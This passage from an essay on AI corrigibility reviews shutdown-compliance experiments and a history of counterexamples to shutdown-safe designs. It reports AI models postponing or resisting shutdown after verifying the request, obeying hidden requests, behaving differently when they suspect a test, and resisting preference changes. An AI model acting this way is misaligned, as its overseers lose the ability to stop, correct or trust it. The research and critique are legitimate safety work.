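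| Model | Didn't comply, signatures available | Didn't comply, no signatures | Obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

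Some models ignored a request because they doubted it was genuine, while others obeyed requests they should have ignored. The toy models leave this problem out by assuming everybody knows what counts as pressing the button. But doubt doesn't explain every case. In the recordings of real developers, about 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. In one test, Kimi K3 verified the request and then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't submitted its finished work.

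### What these tests can tell us about the toy models

The results support one part of the theory, that an unfinished task can give a model a reason to avoid shutdown. In the DeepMind experiment, the resistance disappeared when the task was already complete. But the models also changed their behaviour when somebody reworded an instruction, which an agent whose only goal was to solve maths problems wouldn't do. They act more like the robot in the off-switch game, which is unsure what people want and learns from what they tell it.

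The tests can't confirm or refute the theorems about particular designs, because nobody built the tested models to maximise an indifference formula. The experiments also didn't let the models do most of the things that broke the designs, such as building machines without a halt routine or arranging to be shut down if they had bad luck.

Biyani and colleagues point out that their test measures whether a model obeys a shutdown request, not whether it would try to prevent one. A model that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. The models' goals also came from the tasks they were given, so the results may not apply to unintended goals acquired in training.

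Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of the cases where it didn't comply. When it was warned that a shutdown might come, it did so in 89 per cent of the cases where it still didn't comply. Tests are harder to recognise when they replay real developers' sessions. Other AI models acting as judges rated replayed sessions and genuine conversations about equally likely to be tests.

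A deeper problem, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, is that researchers can safely test only an AI that couldn't overpower them, but they need to know how an AI would behave if it could. The supplement compares this to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse power over a country. The townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is only weak evidence of how he would treat a country.

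That limits what either compliance or resistance in current models can show. The supplement mentions an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed, and says well-informed people had predicted this since the 2000s. A commenter pointed to a later study which found that other models mostly didn't behave this way, and that a lack of ability wasn't the main reason.

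## How reliably did public criticism test these claims?

Testing whether a superintelligent AI accepts shutdown would require building one, but anyone can look for flaws in a design on paper without risk. People have done this with corrigibility proposals since 2010, leaving a record of how long the flaws took to find and who found them. One recent case shows how much readers can miss.

### A formula that rewards ruining the world

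Max Harms, who wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal, proposed a mathematical version in June 2024, in the essay series that opens with *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target"). Harms's AI tries to give a person power, meaning that what the person does makes the world better by the person's own values. To measure this, the formula draws two sets of values at random, v and v′, and supposes that the person really holds v′:

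power = (how v rates the world if the person acts on v) − (how v rates the world if the person acts on v′)

The AI maximises the average of this difference over many draws. Harms reasoned that the AI would do best by serving whatever values the person's actions expressed.

That is wrong if the AI can also tell what the person really values. Suppose people are equally likely to want a park or a library. Getting the one they want is worth 10, getting the other is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −100 to everybody. An obedient AI always builds what the person's actions indicate. A destructive AI builds what the actions indicate only when they don't match the person's real values, and ruins the world when they do.

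| Values drawn | Obedient AI | Destructive AI |
|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same | 10 − 10 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| v and v′ differ | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − (−100) = 110 |
| Average | 5 | 55 |

If the two draws are the same, the ruin cancels out, but if they differ, the ruin appears only in the subtracted term and so raises the score. Real people usually act on their real values, so the destructive AI would nearly always ruin the world.

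Harms found the flaw in 2025 while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. Other researchers had read the essays, apparently without noticing it, but few had studied the mathematics, and as far as Harms knew, nobody else at MIRI had vetted it seriously. The flaw came from a minus sign in front of a term for human values. Arbital had published a warning against almost exactly this after the 2015 formula failed.

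Deleting the subtracted term removes the reward for ruin, but the AI might then accumulate power whenever a person's wishes are unclear. Harms recommended discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale. One reader wanted intensive tests of the idea and possible fixes but didn't know who would run them.

### Fifteen cases

The main counterexamples to corrigibility proposals and related designs, listed below, each exposed faulty reasoning, a failed assumption or a proof of the wrong property.

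| Proposal | Counterexample | Found by, and where | Kind of break | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's first idea for indifference, 2010 | The AI learns something before the random event, 2010 | Nick Bostrom, before publication | Failed assumption | Yes |
| Armstrong's published version, 2010 | Bet with a businessperson, 2014 | Benja Fallenstein, Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum | Wrong property | No |
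| Armstrong's published version, 2010 | Corrupted estimator, 2016 | Armstrong, Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum | Failed assumption | Yes |
| *Corrigibility* formula, 2014 | Button-pressing arm, 2014 | Its authors, same paper | Wrong property | Yes |
| *Corrigibility* formula, 2014 | Missing halt routine, 2014 | Its authors, same paper | Wrong property | Partly |
| lackofcheese's first repair, 2014 | Managing news about both goals, 2014 | Karl, LessWrong | Faulty reasoning | Yes |
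| Soares's do(pressed) version, 2014 | Deal tied to the button variable, 2014 | Armstrong, LessWrong | Failed assumption | Partly |
| Causal indifference in general, 2014 | People who use bombs if the button fails, 2016 | Yudkowsky, in a post by Jessica Taylor, Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum | Wrong property | No |
| Safe interruptibility, 2016 | Several agents learning at once, 2017 | El Mhamdi and colleagues, paper | Failed assumption | Yes, with a weaker definition |
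| Off-switch game, 2016 | Sign error, 2017 | Ryan Carey, paper | Failed assumption | Partly |
| Off-switch game, 2016 | Misleading answers, 2025 | Neth, paper | Failed assumption | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, 2017 | Message from a hostile AI, 2019 | cousin_it, LessWrong | Wrong property | Partly |
| Holtman's car-factory design, 2019 | Sabotage device, by 2020 | Holtman, same paper | Failed assumption | Yes |
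| Thornley's incomplete preferences, 2023 | Survival as evidence of power, by 2025 | Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt, in Thornley's paper | Failed assumption | No |
| Harms's power formula, 2024 | Ruining the world, 2025 | Harms, AI Alignment Forum | Faulty reasoning | No |

Some of these labels are debatable. For instance, the bombs count as a failed assumption under Armstrong and O'Rourke's later definition, which requires a random event that nobody reacts to. But only two of the fifteen are plainly errors in reasoning, and both were in informal arguments.

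Six of the flaws were identified before publication, in the proposal's own paper or in the same comment thread. The median delay was about a year. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, for example, appeared in September 2017, less than a year after the off-switch game. Three flaws took four years or more to identify.

The designers or their close colleagues found at least nine of the fifteen counterexamples. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, who wrote the *Corrigibility* paper together, contributed to six of these. The LessWrong thread where readers repaired their formula has 28 comments from 13 people, but only four of them designed or broke the repairs. By March 2015, a recap of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum's work on corrigibility and related ideas listed fifteen posts, twelve by Armstrong and three by Fallenstein. A decade later, Harms told the interviewer Robert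 Wiblin that effectively nobody worked on corrigibility full-time.

The delays are known only for flaws that somebody found and wrote down, so they can't show how many flaws remain. Suppose any one reader has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a flaw. Three independent readers would all miss it about half the time, and ten would all miss it about 11 per cent of the time. Readers who learned the subject from one another tend to overlook the same things, so ten of them may miss a flaw more often than ten independent readers would.

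### Why people did or didn't look

In the 2014 thread, Soares told lackofcheese that MIRI had already found a similar repair, adding that "our research outstrips our writing speed, unfortunately". lackofcheese wasn't surprised, and replied that outsiders had less reason to work on such problems if MIRI had probably solved them already. Soares apologised and said that MIRI was trying to close the gap between its research and its writing. In the meantime, he could offer only written encouragement and karma, the site's points for popular comments.

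Another commenter mentioned that a workshop in Boston, like MIRI, had unpublished work. Its results built on the paper, and the participants were still writing them up. Outsiders therefore risked repeating finished work and had no way to know which ideas had already failed. The unpublished failures may be the greater loss, since newcomers could have used a public list of them to decide what not to try.

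Prize money went mostly to proposals. Six days before the 2019 oracle contest closed, Wei Dai suggested that such contests reserve some of the prize money for good comments. Entrants already had a reason to attack their rivals' entries, but people who hadn't entered could make an important criticism and receive nothing. Wei Dai also wanted to reward people for finding flaws in the criticisms. Armstrong called it a good idea, and a fifth of that contest's prize money went to critics.

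The AI Alignment Awards asked for "novel contributions", which could include negative results, and Snyder won a prize for one. Snyder's proof is more useful to later designers than a counterexample to a single formula, because it identifies two conditions that no design can satisfy together. But someone who breaks a proposal a year after the contest deadline usually receives only its author's thanks.

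Designers had their own reason to look for flaws because they wanted something that worked. When MIRI announced the 2014 formula, it wrote in the abstract that no proposal had yet met all the requirements and that the problem was "wide-open". The researchers lost little by publishing the arm and the halt routine alongside the formula, since they weren't selling it. A company that relied on a similar formula to show that its product was safe would have much more to lose.

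### What the forums did well and badly

The exchanges were often quick and precise. Anyone who accepted Soares's formula could check Armstrong's blackmail deal with a little arithmetic, and Soares did and conceded. Taylor published *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* without a solution to either problem. Another forum writer had tried to define corrigibility by who can stop the AI. After a reader's question, the writer reread the proposal and admitted that it left out conditions about timing.

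The same precision helped eliminate bad counterexamples. In the comments on *Double indifference is better indifference*, Taylor's subagent counterexample seemed to break Armstrong's method until the two clarified a definition. Without that exchange, readers might have mistaken a correct objection to the 2015 formula for an objection to a different design. One reader also had to get past a misprint in the calculation, a 5 that should have been 42.

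But that exchange also shows that the forums preserved lessons poorly. The commenter who supplied the clearer coin-flip explanation had been confused by the same thing long before. In 2010, readers had worked through a similar misunderstanding about lottery tickets. The coin-flip explanation was posted under a technical post that had replaced an obsolete one, and a newcomer was unlikely to find it there.

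Some counterexamples survive only because somebody else wrote them down. Bostrom's is in Armstrong's report, Yudkowsky's bombs are in Taylor's post, and Tarsney and Greenblatt's case is in Thornley's paper. This patchy record-keeping may be why Harms's minus sign and the utility-indifference proposal that a reader posted in 2025 both repeated work from about a decade earlier. Formal papers can keep better records. For example, the later version of Holtman's car-factory paper lists its corrections, including one for rounding errors in the simulator that had made a few button presses arrive a step late.

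Nobody divided up the work of checking proposals. A proposal got attention if it interested a few particular people at the time, and critics didn't go through a list of standard attacks, such as bets on the button, subagents or people who respond by other means. If nobody has published a counterexample to Hudson's transformation or Nayebi's ranked values, they may be sound, or few people may have tried to find one.

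### How cryptographers test ciphers

Cryptography also relies on public attack, but with far more people and clearer rules. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers therefore publish their ciphers and invite others to break them.

In 1997, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for a new standard cipher. It accepted 15 candidates, and the rival teams had an interest in breaking each other's ciphers. Cryptographers broke one of them, MAGENTA, during the conference where its designers presented it. In 2000, NIST chose Rijndael, now known as AES.

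Cryptographers can measure partial progress toward breaking a cipher. AES with its shortest key scrambles data in ten rounds, and they can attack versions with six or seven rounds to see how much margin remains. They also agree in advance on what counts as a break. In one common test, the attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one, and wins by guessing which it was noticeably more than half the time. An attacker who recovers a key can prove it by showing the key.

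Critics of a corrigibility proposal can't start by breaking a shorter version, as they could with a cipher, or settle the matter by recovering a key. *Corrigibility* lists five requirements that come closest to an agreed test, but it describes them as intuitive, and people still disagree over whether Holtman's design meets the fourth. Critics must also persuade others that a scenario is fair. Thornley could answer Tarsney and Greenblatt by arguing that few agents would have the beliefs their scenario requires.

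Cryptographers know that a scheme can survive years of public scrutiny and still be insecure. SIKE, an encryption scheme based on an idea from 2011, had reached the fourth round of a NIST competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in July 2022. Their program broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, using a theorem from 1997 that specialists in the scheme had overlooked. If well-motivated experts can miss such a flaw for a decade, a few years without a counterexample on a forum are weak evidence for a corrigibility proposal.

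### Lakatos's polyhedra

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a gentler process in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue first published in 1963–64. A teacher and pupils discuss Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that corners − edges + faces = 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher's proof starts by removing one face and stretching the rest flat. A pupil then suggests a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

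One response from the pupils, which Lakatos calls monster-barring, is to say that the hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron. Another is to retreat to a class of solids that seems safe, such as convex ones. Lakatos prefers to find the step in the proof that fails and make it a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube fails at the stretching step, because after removing one face you still can't flatten both surfaces into a single sheet. The theorem then covers the solids that can be flattened, and the counterexample has shown why the theorem holds.

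Much of the history of corrigibility consists of responses to counterexamples. Armstrong considered forbidding all deals that exist only because of how the agent's algorithm works. This came close to simply banning the counterexample, and he thought the rule too rigid. Holtman's theorem about uploads improves on this by including the condition that nothing outside the computer reacts to the stored signal. Soares's version had failed on that point.

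Adding a condition to a theorem about solids only reduces the number of solids it covers, but engineers who rely on a theorem about an agent also have to make each condition true. If the theorem requires that nobody bets on whether the button will be pressed, somebody has to prevent such bets for as long as the agent runs, including bets offered by people who have read the theorem. Lakatos's method can therefore keep improving a theorem even if nobody can build an agent that meets its conditions.

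Public criticism can also raise questions that no proof can settle. Fallenstein asked whether a more complicated combination of U_N and U_S could escape the *Corrigibility* paper's negative results. Under the most natural precise version of the question, the demands on the combined function completely determine the agent's behaviour, and every function that meets them leads to the same bad choices. Going further requires deciding which other versions of the demands would be acceptable, which Fallenstein regarded as a more philosophical question.

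### Building and breaking on purpose

Paul Christiano, who won a prize in the oracle contest for a criticism, adopted a standard method at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) of alternating between proposals and counterexamples. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* presents this method as a game in which a "builder" suggests a way to train an AI and a "breaker" tries to construct a case where it works badly. The builder then changes the strategy, and the two repeat the process.

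The report concerns an AI that predicts what sensors will show. Someone could tamper with a camera so that a bad outcome looks good, and the AI might know this. The builder wants to train the AI to answer questions about what really happened. The simplest strategy is to reward answers that agree with people's judgements in cases they can check. The breaker points out that the AI could instead learn to say what an observer would believe. It would give the same answers in training as a truthful AI would, but the wrong answer when someone tampers with the camera.

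A critic doesn't have to show that a counterexample is likely to occur. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), ARC accepts that such cases may never come up in practice, but asks for a strategy "for which we can't think of any counterexample". This strict test avoids the arguments about probability that Thornley had with his critics, but it may also reject methods that would work in nearly every real system.

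ARC, then about a year old and consisting of Christiano and Mark Xu, ran a contest that invited the public to play as builders, mainly to find people to hire. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but the problem remained unsolved. A later ARC prize offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two self-contained questions about algorithms. It also drew useful entries but no complete solution. A job or a research income gives people a better reason to keep looking than karma does, but both contests asked mainly for solutions rather than criticism.

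*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes the game as partly the ordinary method of philosophy, and recommends playing it cooperatively, since both players want a strategy that works. Players who cooperate can record each counterexample beside the strategy it defeats in a single document, instead of leaving them scattered across forum threads. But when the same few people play both roles, a strategy passes once they can't think of another counterexample. Harms had also looked for problems with the power formula before publishing it, but missed the most important one.

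### Checking proofs by machine

Lean, a widely used proof assistant, can now do some of this work. It accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel can verify every step. Harms's formula doesn't reward obedience, so a designer who tried to prove in Lean that it does would have failed. The same goes for lackofcheese's first repair. In the other thirteen cases, Lean would have accepted correct proofs of any claims about the designs that were precise enough to prove, and all the counterexamples would still apply.

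Formalizing a proof in Lean requires writing down its assumptions. This can expose a weak condition, but it can't show whether the condition is true of the world. Lean can even hide a weak condition. The 2015 formula requires every action to leave some chance that nobody presses the button, because a conditional expectation involves dividing by that probability. Lean's main mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, so Theorem 4 holds there without the condition, and an action that makes a press certain gets a value of 0. If every other action were worth −5, the agent would force a press even though the proof was valid.

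A person still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) points out that no automatic method can do this in general. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes using AI to formalise statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger reorganisations until a human constructed counterexamples to the statements. The paper recommends that people review every statement, and look for counterexamples to any nontrivial inequality, before anyone tries to prove it.

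Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked version of a corrigibility theorem, but researchers have begun to check related claims:

| Work | What Lean checked | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) | The theorem that consistent preferences amount to maximising expected utility | Whether any real AI satisfies the definition of safety that the paper adds |
| *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) | Seventeen theorems behind one part of a model of human oversight | Inequalities that need real analysis |
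| *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) | Results about coding agents that improve themselves | Statistical claims, which enter as assumptions |
| *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) | Outcomes of games between programs that can read each other's code | Some pairings that depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs |

*From Axioms to Algorithms* claims to offer much stronger guarantees about alignment than informal reasoning does. Its Lean code includes a condition labelled "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes", which sets an upper bound on such outcomes. The condition defines a safe AI but doesn't show that anyone has built one. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* is more careful. It lists its assumptions and includes examples to show that they can hold. Without such examples, its theorems might apply only to agents that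 can't exist.

The proof checker can also be wrong. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes a bug in Lean's kernel that people found with the help of an OpenAI model. Adversarial testing by AI then revealed three more problems, and an OpenAI agent used one of them in two ways to prove a false statement. Lean's developers fixed them all. Such bugs matter less to corrigibility than the gap between theorem and reality, which the paper illustrates with a monitor for AI systems. A safety argument relied on the monitor, but the version in use in July didn't cover every path.

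The title refers to an asymmetry that also applies to corrigibility. A safety claim is a claim that no possible step of a program does anything forbidden. A single forbidden step refutes it, but observing permitted steps, however many, can't prove it. A proof can cover every possible step at once, but people then have to trust its assumptions. Thorstad's criticism of the shutdown theorems is about such assumptions, so a proof checker can't settle it.

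### Searching for counterexamples by machine

AI systems have become good at finding counterexamples in mathematics. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Vahab Mirrokni describe asking a model to choose an open question from a paper and solve it. The model chose a 2015 conjecture about assigning items to people as the items arrive, and refuted it with an example of three items and two people after checking all six arrival orders. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists ten noteworthy conjectures that AI tried to disprove in 2026.

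The three-step model of the shutdown problem is about as small as that example, so a program could vary the actions, probabilities and utilities and search for a case where the agent gives up normal work to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. It would probably have found the arm in the 2015 formula almost immediately, and it could have tested Harms's formula on a world with two sets of values. It could also run the same standard attacks on every new proposal, which the forums never did.

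Someone would still have to decide which counterexamples mattered. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tested language models on randomly chosen conjectures, found that some counterexamples, such as the trivial group, which has a single element, were so simple that the models had probably misunderstood what the authors meant. According to *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*, one of the ten disproofs is reportedly invalid because the AI used a group that the conjecture doesn't cover. A search for corrigibility failures would turn up similar cases, such as an agent with only one available action.

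A program can also search only the model it is given. The original three-step model contains no businessperson, bombs or second oracle, so the program would never find the counterexamples that depend on them. A language model trained on text about bets and bombs might propose such additions, as Fallenstein and Yudkowsky did, but people would still have to judge whether the scenarios were fair.
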